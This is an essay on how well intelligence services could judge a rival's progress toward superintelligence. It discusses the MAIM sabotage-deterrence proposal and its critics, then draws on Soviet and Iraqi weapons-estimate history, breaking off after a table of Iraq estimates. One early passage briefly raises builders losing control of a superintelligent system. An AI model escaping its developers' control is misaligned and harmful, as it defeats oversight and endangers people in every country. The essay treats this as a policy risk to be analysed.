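# How well could states detect a rival nearing dangerous AI capability?

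## Why deterrence by sabotage depends on intelligence

Intelligence services try to judge how close foreign states are to weapons that those states do not yet have, or do not admit to having. Officials call such judgements estimates, a term that covers what a rival has, what it intends and what it will soon be able to do. Governments have based sanctions and air strikes on estimates, and there are long records of how estimates of the Soviet, Iraqi, Libyan, Iranian and North Korean weapons programmes turned out. Strategists now ask whether the same services could judge a rival's progress in artificial intelligence, because one much-discussed proposal for keeping the peace between AI powers depends on their being able to.

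*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, and this threat is meant to deter it from trying. MAIM therefore assumes that rivals can tell when a project has come too close to succeeding.

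### The fear and the threat

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why states would fear a rival with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers. That rival might build missile defences good enough to cancel other states' nuclear deterrents, and it could keep fielding new weapons faster than they could respond. Its promises of good behaviour would not reassure them, since little could hold a dominant state to its word. Other countries would also be in danger if the builders lost control of their system.

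On this account, even a short lead could be enough because of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all AI research and development and each generation builds the next. A country a few months ahead when the recursion began might open a gap that its rivals never close. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore propose recursion as a red line, the activity or capability that would trigger a response.

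In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not give a leader much confidence in a disarming first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because such an attack is enormously complex and nobody can rehearse it. In another chapter, Karl Mueller argues that leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe about a rival's progress and its consequences, which somewhat weakens Fearon's argument. If Mueller is right, a state could go to war over a capability that its rival was never going to achieve.

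Under MAIM, the threatened response escalates in steps. It starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Next come open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two reasons to escalate slowly: the target gets a chance to back down, and an attacker unsure whether milder methods work can find out. Espionage is the mildest of these hostile acts, and it is also how a state learns whether it has any reason to take the next step, what to attack, and whether the attack worked.

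MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could absorb a first strike and still destroy the attacker. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM turns the older doctrine upside down, since secure retaliation kept the nuclear peace, not a standing threat to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that nuclear deterrence is retaliation while MAIM is preemption, and they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. By Mueller's distinction, "preventive" is the more accurate word, because a preemptive attack forestalls a blow the enemy is about to land, while a preventive one is a decision to fight sooner rather than later, in this case to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have.

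MAIM depends much more on intelligence than deterrence by retaliation does. A government can retaliate once it recognises missiles in flight or explosions on its own soil, but under MAIM it has to judge from the outside when a rival's unfinished project has gone far enough to sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence was effective partly because it had a clear red line and clear visibility, and that AI development has neither.

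In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney later gave rough odds for a scenario in which the United States leads. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting near-total loss of power if the United States alone built superintelligence, 60% on China then acting forcefully enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and 60% on the United States then backing down. The chance of all three is about 25%. The first estimate depends on detection. Delaney expects China to follow American work closely, but he allows that a sudden algorithmic advance could surprise it, and that predicting what a new technology will do is far harder than spying on its present state.

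### What an estimate has to settle

Hendrycks and colleagues are confident about detection. They write that an exploit for the iPhone, or for the workplace messaging service Slack, would be enough to spy on most companies. They also say that satellites easily find undeclared data centres, though satellite images show little of the work inside. Inspections could supplement espionage, and states could threaten sabotage to obtain them. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat depends on the monitoring it is meant to secure.

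Each of these methods helps with a different part of the task. An analyst judging a rival's AI project has four questions to answer:

- Does the project exist?
- How far along is it?
- How fast is it moving?
- What is it for?

A satellite picture of a large new building with heavy cooling equipment is evidence that a project exists, but shows little else. Messages taken from an engineer's phone might show how far the work has progressed, if the engineers themselves know. MIRI points out that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be even at a single task, such as finding software flaws, and that further training and added tools can extend a model's abilities after the main training run. To judge how fast a project is advancing, an analyst needs several such observations over time, and the pace may change between them.

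Purpose may be the hardest of the four to determine. A model that writes better software is also likely to be more useful for AI research, so a commercial product and the first stage of a recursion can look alike, even to a spy on site. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this difficulty and want states to learn to tell destabilising projects from acceptable uses, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers.

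A state could wrongly judge that a rival is close to the threshold (a false alarm) or fail to see that it is close (a missed warning). Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of each in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had started using a powerful new model design.

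Unless its evidence improves, an intelligence service that raises the alarm more readily will miss fewer real threats but raise more false alarms. The balance a government chooses depends on which error it fears more. If it thinks ignoring a real threat would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, it does better to attack once it puts the chance of a real threat above one in ten. Leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake might set an even lower threshold, and evidence that meets it is not hard to find.

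Analysts can base estimates of a state's nuclear progress on its fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Making this material is the slowest part of most programmes and takes specialised plants that few other industries need. Analysts who know how much material a state holds and how fast its plants work can calculate its breakout time, the time it would need to make enough for one weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues liken compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, to fissile material on the grounds that governments can track and measure shipments of both.

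### Arnold's objection

The MAIM proposal puts most of its emphasis on compute, chips and data centres, which Arnold calls potentially unreliable proxies for progress. New algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter as much, and tracking chip shipments would not reveal them. His example is R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than American firms were using for their leading models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

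The DeepSeek case is good evidence that a count of chips can mislead, but weaker evidence that a state would miss a bid for superintelligence. DeepSeek was a company releasing a product and had no attacker to hide from. The claim that American intelligence gave no warning is also an inference from the officials' surprise.

MAIM also requires a period in which a project is recognisably dangerous but still unfinished, and Arnold fears that rapid progress could shrink that period to nothing. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a fast takeoff, a rise to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, though whether outsiders could recognise a recursion in that time is also disputed. Even if a fast takeoff never happens, two governments that think it possible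 may each expect the other to strike on suspicion and conclude that they should strike first.

Arnold also expects development to be widely dispersed. He counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, the most capable of their day, with more in allied countries, and some of them operate from several sites. He thinks China can monitor Western laboratories more easily than the West can monitor Chinese ones, because Western laboratories guard their secrets badly, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on surveillance at home. However, Chinese firms increasingly publish their models for anyone to examine. MAIM's proponents suggest AI-assisted verification for a future in which AI development needs less centralisation, but Arnold replies that the tools do not yet exist and might arrive too late.

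This part of the objection doesn't distinguish between people and hardware. More teams in more places do mean more people to spy on, but the hardware has so far been hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point to billions of dollars' worth of it in data centres so large and hot that nobody can easily put them underground. While that remains true, a dozen laboratories still depend on a limited number of very large sites. Wildeford and Delaney think advances in distributed computing, or concealed data centres, could change this.

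Arnold's last worry is that a laboratory's government has no good way of telling a monitor from a thief, since a spy who can read the laboratory's results can often copy them too. A state that fears sabotage also has strong reasons to tighten its secrecy and to spread false reports that it is further behind than it is. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly tolerated some of each other's spying, and Arnold thinks it is an open question whether AI rivals would do the same. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI work. That is surely right, so MAIM would increase spying less than Arnold suggests. But it would make the consequences of spying more serious, since a spy's report could lead to an attack.

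### A difficulty of any AI race

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold's overall objection that the dangers he blames on MAIM come from racing to superintelligence. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict. But they argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage even if no one had written a doctrine about it, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war. They think MAIM brings some order to this impulse by having rivals discuss red lines beforehand, start with mild measures, and work towards verification, meaning inspections and other agreed ways of checking each other's conduct.

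They add that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that line is, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The reply is convincing about the source of the trouble, because writers who are not defending MAIM describe the same problem. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so two governments could go to war each believing it had a good chance of winning. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, but his plan still calls for learning as much as possible about what China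 is doing.

The reply does not make the estimates more accurate, however, and MAIM makes a bad one more dangerous. A government that misjudges its rival might otherwise panic or do nothing, but under MAIM it has announced in advance that it will act. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The ladder offers some protection, since a false alarm does far less harm if it ends in a spoiled training run than in a missile strike.

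### Weapons programmes as a test

No one can yet measure how well intelligence services foresee a rival's superintelligence. The nearest substitute is their record on nuclear weapons programmes because, as Wildeford and Delaney note in a footnote, the red line for countries outside the recognised nuclear powers has been building the bomb, not firing it. Governments have watched for rivals crossing that line for some eighty years. Some of those rivals lied about their work, and at times sabotage or bombing was under discussion, much as it would be under MAIM. In many cases inspectors, defectors or archives later showed what had actually existed, so historians can compare the estimates with the facts.

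If past successes at detecting nuclear programs depended mostly on tracking fissile material, and compute can't be tracked as well, those successes would be weak evidence that states could detect dangerous AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military uses of AI are virtually indistinguishable, whereas nuclear technology has narrow uses and infrastructure that outsiders can observe. There may also be no event that proves a rival has dangerous AI. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples after the first Soviet nuclear test, but superintelligence is unlikely to leave an equivalent trace.

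AI development is easier to watch than a bomb programme in some ways. AI companies sell their models to the public, recruit openly and attract investors by announcing what they have built, which bomb programmes do not do. Missiles and germ weapons, like AI, also require no fissile material that a rival could track. Volpe places the technology behind germ weapons with AI among those whose peaceful and military uses are hardest to tell apart. The Soviet Union worked on nuclear weapons, missiles and germ weapons, and American intelligence had to estimate its progress on each.

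## The Soviet Union: a bomb expected too late, missiles counted too high, germ weapons missed

American analysts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. They then greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force and missed most of a germ-weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Three cases are too few to give an error rate, which researchers have tried to calculate for nuclear estimates as a whole. But the rival and most of the agencies watching it were the same each time, so it is easier to see what about each weapon misled the analysts.

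### The atomic bomb

The Office of Reports and Estimates, the CIA's first analytical branch, was responsible for predicting the Soviet bomb. In October 1946 its analysts gave the question one paragraph in a paper on several Soviet weapons, and put the first bomb at some time between 1950 and 1953. Over almost three years, the forecast became more precise but less accurate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the changes. In December 1947 the analysts thought a bomb before 1953 doubtful and were almost certain there would be none before 1951. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949.

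The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later, on 29 August, in Kazakhstan. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters to catch radioactive dust. One filter paper measured 85 counts per minute, 35 above the alert threshold, according to Northrup and Rock's CIA journal article on the detection. It was the system's 112th alert, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused all the others. According to Burr (2009), who edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive, more flights and laboratory tests showed that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. President Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier, CIA analysts who had not heard the news issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

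The sampling flights had been running routinely only since that spring, so the United States might well have missed a test held a year earlier. The flights did detect the Soviet test when it came, but by then the Soviets already had a bomb, and a government that wants to stop a rival from getting a weapon needs to know sooner.

Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date its analysts had thought a Soviet bomb possible. One senator, who had just heard mid-1953 read out as the most probable date, called it a "very bad mis-estimate". The bomb had arrived nearly four years before that date.

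Much of the error came from misjudging the Soviet uranium supply. Every bomb programme needs uranium, and geologists thought they could judge roughly how much a country had. Prewar surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore. The United States and Britain had taken control of most of the rich deposits elsewhere and restricted exports of processing equipment. The surveys were right about quality, as the Soviets often had to use ore that was 1 or 2% uranium, when the best Western ore was at least half uranium. But by 1946 they were mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence had no direct evidence of, and this ore was good enough for a bomb programme.

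The CIA had information that should have made it less confident. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Steury can find no non-nuclear use for so much calcium of that purity. Shipping papers later showed railway wagons of the calcium going to a uranium plant near Moscow, and analysts calculated that it could make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

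In June 1947 they sensibly concluded that the Soviets seemed to be building two large reactors to produce plutonium. They then set that conclusion aside because geological figures implied that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a project of that size, trusting an estimate of what the Soviets had over evidence of what they were doing.

The same analysts used the American project to estimate the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. They assumed that in June 1947 the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942, and would advance from there no faster than the Americans, who took 31 months to reach their first test in July 1945. That gave January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets beat it by four months. They had German scientists and an official American history of the bomb project to draw on, and they knew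 for certain that a bomb was possible, which the Americans in 1942 had not.

In the summer of 1948, Hillenkoetter sent Truman *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which included a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress a year earlier. Whether or not the report was true, it was easy to read as a sign that the bomb was far off. But a leader worried about slow progress may also put more resources into a project.

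Better evidence did not make the predicted dates accurate. The estimate of 1 July 1949 was the first to rest on reliable intelligence instead of educated guesses, according to a State Department note that accompanied it. Analysts had proof that the Soviets were making heavy water on a large scale. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, and the practical choices were heavy water and very pure graphite. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium before mid-1951. The note reported "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite but did not rule out a graphite reactor. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came from a graphite reactor in the Urals. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had told Stalin in 1946 that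 graphite was the quicker route. The CIA had detected Soviet heavy-water production and measured it reasonably well, but that production did not determine when the first bomb would be ready.

Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, sent home thousands of pages of technical material, and the first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design. Burr estimates that the spying saved the Soviets a year or two. The Office of Reports and Estimates believed they had gained nothing from it. Steury finds the same view in a CIA paper of July 1950, months after the arrest of the physicist Klaus Fuchs, one of the most important spies.

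Stolen knowledge shortens the work without any extra ore, factories or staff for an outsider to notice. But spying explains only part of the mistake. If it saved the Soviets two years, they would otherwise have tested a bomb in about August 1951, still well before the forecast of mid-1953. The British, who also relied heavily on uranium figures, had forecast January 1951, which would have been a good guess if the Soviets had had no spies.

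Steury considers several deeper causes. Henry Lowenhaupt, who worked on the problem for the CIA, blamed hubris for the neglect of the Bitterfeld reports. Many of the analysts were scientists, who may have been uncomfortable with the softer evidence from secret sources. The subject also got little attention. None of the about 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The office was busier with Berlin, Italy, and whether Moscow meant to attack the West, and it correctly concluded that Moscow did not.

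The surprise helped prompt NSC 68, an American policy paper of April 1950 that called for a massive increase in military spending. Burr adds that the bomb emboldened Stalin to approve North Korea's invasion of the South. When the CIA had to assess the next big Soviet weapon, officials had good reason to fear underestimating it.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets were giving the missile extremely high priority and might even be running a "crash" programme. Politicians began to talk of a missile gap in the Soviets' favour, and in 1959 the secretary of defence told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times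 as many missiles as the United States.

Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, compared the forecast that the agencies issued in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
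| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Yet the agencies understood the missile itself quite well. A panel of outside experts that met in August 1959 correctly put its weight at about 500,000 pounds and its warhead at 6,000 pounds. The panel also noticed that the Soviets had carried out only 15 tests since its last meeting, rather than the 20 to 30 it had expected, and concluded that this was not a crash programme.

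In about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few of these missiles, but nobody in Washington knew. The SS-6, as the Americans called it, was huge, needed a great deal of ground equipment, and used super-cold fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long. The Soviets preferred to wait for a smaller missile. American analysts saw the SS-6 tests continue and assumed that deployment would follow. Telemetry, the radio data that a missile sends back in flight, could reveal the missile's capabilities but not the decision to build only a few.

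Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, boasted in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted the statement as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev wanted his rivals to overestimate Soviet strength, but a state afraid of sabotage would rather look weaker than it was.

By spring 1960, strangely, nobody could find the Soviet missile force. An interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts could explain part of this by the fact that the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, had photographed only some of the country. But they had also asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and from the answers they estimated that a large Soviet force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, whose work should have left many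 traces. Comparison with American experience had misled analysts about the bomb, but it was useful here because they used it to estimate the physical size of the job rather than its timetable.

The Air Force drew the opposite conclusion, that the agencies were failing to collect the crucial evidence. In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a single forecast. The CIA's director favoured an estimate of 400 missiles by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. With so little evidence, each service could easily believe the figure that suited its budget. Participants added 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say served the individual services' short-term interests.

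By then the forecasts had shaped American politics. Senators questioned Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, so harshly in January 1960 that he ordered a new push to find the missiles. One result was a U-2 flight on 1 May to photograph suspected launch sites. The Soviets shot the plane down and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, and American flights over the Soviet Union ended. John Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in that year's presidential campaign. *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* (1981), a memoir from inside American intelligence, describes press reports that the Soviets had hundreds of operational launchers and the United States none. In March 1961 Kennedy, now president, asked Congress for more money for missile submarines and to expand capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs. The case for hurrying had rested partly on Soviet missiles that did not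 exist, although the United States would probably have built many of its new missiles anyway.

Satellites replaced the lost U-2 sooner than analysts had hoped. In August 1960 a CORONA satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from orbit, and a December mission covered an ICBM site for the first time. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but showed far more ground.

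Two other sources helped analysts make sense of them. One was an explosion at Tyuratam in October 1960 that killed or injured hundreds of people. The CIA slowly worked out that it involved a new type of missile, which made it more plausible that the Soviets had held back on the old one. The other was Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, who told them in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. His word wasn't enough by itself, and in June the agencies still jointly estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, although the Army and Navy thought they had only "a few".

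Photographs taken that summer led the agencies to cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, dated 21 September 1961, which the State Department has since published. They had identified three ICBM complexes under construction and a possible fourth, two of them in places nobody had previously suspected. Each was a large fixed installation with pairs of launch pads, a railway spur and probably eight launchers. The agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs.

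Even this estimate was too high, if the later count of four launchers in mid-1961 is right. The Air Force still estimated about 50, partly because Soviet foreign policy was aggressive, which is weak evidence of launcher numbers. But the new estimate was much more accurate than earlier ones, and so was the forecast. The complexes took at least 18 months to build, so analysts who could see the construction sites could work out how many launchers would be ready and when. They predicted 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

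The new evidence strongly supported the agencies' earlier view of the Soviet medium-range missile force, so they had not been biased towards alarm about all Soviet missiles. The same September estimate put that force at 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within reach of Europe. Khrushchev could strike Europe, but he had exaggerated his ability to hit the United States with missiles.

### Biopreparat

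The Soviet Union built the largest germ-weapons programme in history in the 1970s and 1980s, while satellites were still passing overhead. In 1972 it had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but had no system for checking compliance. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian biotechnology institutes and factories, to do the banned work. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) puts Biopreparat at 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 employees at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 people in parallel Ministry of Defence laboratories.

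Western governments knew little of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a study by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They judged American intelligence on the programme "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s. Davis blames a loss of interest. After the United States gave up its own germ weapons in 1969, Western governments closed intelligence desks, and people who understood the technology retired or moved to other work. Officials had come to think that germ weapons did not work well and that only nuclear weapons really mattered, an attitude Davis calls nuclear blindness.

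They had one major warning in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped in Sverdlovsk, the site of a military germ-weapons laboratory, and at least 68 people died. The CIA suspected weapons research. Soviet officials kept blaming contaminated meat despite repeated American protests, and a Russian president admitted the truth only after the Soviet collapse (The Spectator, 1993). The radioactive dust of 1949 could only have come from an atomic explosion, but people do catch anthrax from bad meat, so the cause of the outbreak could be disputed. Davis recalls that in 1979 a senior British official described the threat from germ weapons as nebulous.

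Neglect explains only some of the failure, since a more attentive service would still have had little to look at. Growing anthrax for a weapon takes fermenters, which vaccine and antibiotic makers also use. There was no scarce raw material to track, because a small seed culture can multiply to fill the fermenters. A photograph could show that a site was large, but not what grew inside. Biopreparat's hiring also looked normal, because it recruited the kind of biologists who were building up the drug and biotechnology industries in other countries. About 15% of its work was genuinely civilian.

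The programme's managers also hid its purpose from most of their own staff. A University of Maryland (2013) presentation based on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history describes two layers of cover. The first was that an institute did ordinary civilian research. Employees who needed to know more were told that it was developing defences against germ weapons. Only a small group was cleared to know that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with 4,200 staff, that group numbered 30. A foreign intelligence service that recruited someone at Vector would most likely have heard one of the cover stories, perhaps from a person who believed it. But the secrecy can't have been perfect, since one senior scientist in the programme thought that only someone very naive could have failed to guess what the work was for.

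In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The germ weapons programme he described was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to a Federation of American Scientists profile. Pasechnik could reveal so much because he was one of the few people who knew what his institute was for. Western intelligence had gone about fifteen years without such a source until he chose to defect.

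The deception continued despite a well-placed witness. The United States and Britain confronted Moscow privately in May 1990. When Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, brought the official reply to the Foreign Ministry, the deputy minister said he knew none of it was true. Western experts inspected some of the institutes in January 1991, and their hosts lied to them about what they saw. Alibekov defected in 1992, and that September Russia signed a statement admitting that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

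The same satellites watched the Soviet missile complexes and germ institutes, and the same strict secrecy protected them. Cameras could settle how many launchers there were because a launcher is big, stays in one place and has no civilian use. The institutes were also big and fixed, but cameras couldn't see the work inside that made them dangerous. Knowledge stolen from the Manhattan Project was even harder to detect because it required no building. In AI, large data centres resemble the launchers, laboratories that mix commercial and military research resemble the institutes, and training methods resemble the stolen knowledge.

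The Soviets also had reason to be unsure of the Americans. In the 1960s American agencies used double agents to mislead Soviet intelligence about American germ weapons, and after 1969 they spread the false story that the United States had kept a secret programme going. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this a horrendous mistake, because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the other side was cheating. Its effect is doubtful, since none of the available Politburo records mention it and no former Soviet official the researchers interviewed had heard of it.

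Some of the most important facts about the Soviet programme are still disputed. Davis wrote that intercontinental missiles carrying plague were ready for launch before 1985. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviets never completed or tested such a system on the SS-18, one of the missiles Davis mentions. The defectors came from Biopreparat, and Zilinskas has described the military side of the programme as larger, more important and still unknown to outsiders. Foreign inspectors have never been inside its three main laboratories.

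## Iraq: a programme missed before 1991 and one imagined in 2002

In November 1990 American intelligence agencies thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. In October 2002 they reported that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, which had ended in 1991. The first mistake was a large part of why they made the second. Iraq had also learned, when Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, that a nuclear project foreigners could see might be attacked.

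### The strike on Osirak

France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a research reactor, Osirak. Iraq had asked for a different design that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had started up.

The danger depended largely on how much plutonium the reactor could make in a year. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, lists estimates of about 1 kilogram by the CIA, 2 by the Iraqis, 4 by the French and 8 by the Israelis. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. By the estimate of Israel, the government with the most to fear, Iraq would have needed less than a year to make enough for one bomb, compared with five years by the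 CIA's estimate.

All these figures depend on Iraq being able to cheat unnoticed, which Reiter doubts. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians were on site every day, and France controlled the fuel supply.

Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Within months Saddam had released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, but these figures are second-hand and only a rough guide.

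The new programme was also much harder to see. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build nuclear weapons and accepting inspections. Jafar persuaded Saddam not to withdraw, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants and to block the heat that reconnaissance might detect.

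Defenders of the strike say it delayed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, argued that the raid delayed Saddam just long enough that he had no bomb in the Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections stopped him for good. Jeremy Tamsett makes the most careful version of the argument. He thinks the loss of the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it never mastered.

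Braut-Hegghammer accepts part of this. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer 2016) describes how the programme made little progress for years after the strike. But in an opinion article about a possible attack on Iran, she answers the claim that bombing buys time by asking "time to do what?" In Iraq, she writes, later air strikes achieved little, containment crumbled and regime change was a disaster. Reiter goes further and argues that the raid caused little delay, because inspectors would have stopped Osirak from producing a bomb anyway. He adds that Iraqi scientists had not solved several problems of weapon design by 1991, so Iraq would probably have had no bomb by then even without the raid.

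Nobody can know how long the raid delayed Iraq, if it did, because that depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact Osirak. The evidence is better that the programme became harder to see. Before the raid, Iraq's main hope of a bomb was a French-built reactor with French technicians on site, and afterwards it was a set of hidden plants. A state that sabotages a rival's visible project may likewise lose sight of the next one. That may not always happen. *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011) reports that Braut-Hegghammer herself thought Iraq's situation unique and warned against using it to predict the effect of strikes elsewhere.

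### What inspectors found in 1991

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American agencies forecast that Iraq would have its first nuclear bomb in the late 1990s. They chose that date because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the presidential WMD Commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman. Iraq did have such a programme, and after the invasion it had begun a crash effort to finish a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq declared, had also missed the programme.

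Inspectors had far more access after the war. In early summer 1991 they confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted to large programmes using several methods. One was electromagnetic isotope separation, which uses magnets to separate the lighter kind of uranium, which a bomb needs, from the heavier kind. The United States had used this method in the Manhattan Project but then dropped it for more efficient ones, and by the 1980s most experts thought it obsolete. Iraq was also working on gas centrifuges, which separate the two kinds by spinning uranium gas at high speed. It had only a few by 1990 but planned to build 1,000. American agencies learned that the programme had gone "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization".

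After the war, British analysts also revised their estimate of when Iraq could have made its first weapon, bringing it forward two years to 1993, according to Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry. Reiter reports two further estimates, by Jafar and by David Albright, a former weapons inspector. Both cover only the supply of enriched uranium, which is one part of what a bomb requires.

| Who made the estimate | What they expected |
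|---|---|
| American agencies, November 1990 | First bomb in the late 1990s |
| British analysts, before the war | First bomb in 1995 |
| British analysts, after the war | First bomb by 1993 |
| Jafar, 1990 | Enough uranium for one bomb in 1993 or 1994 |
| Albright, looking back | Enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 |
| Braut-Hegghammer, looking back | First bomb in the mid-1990s |

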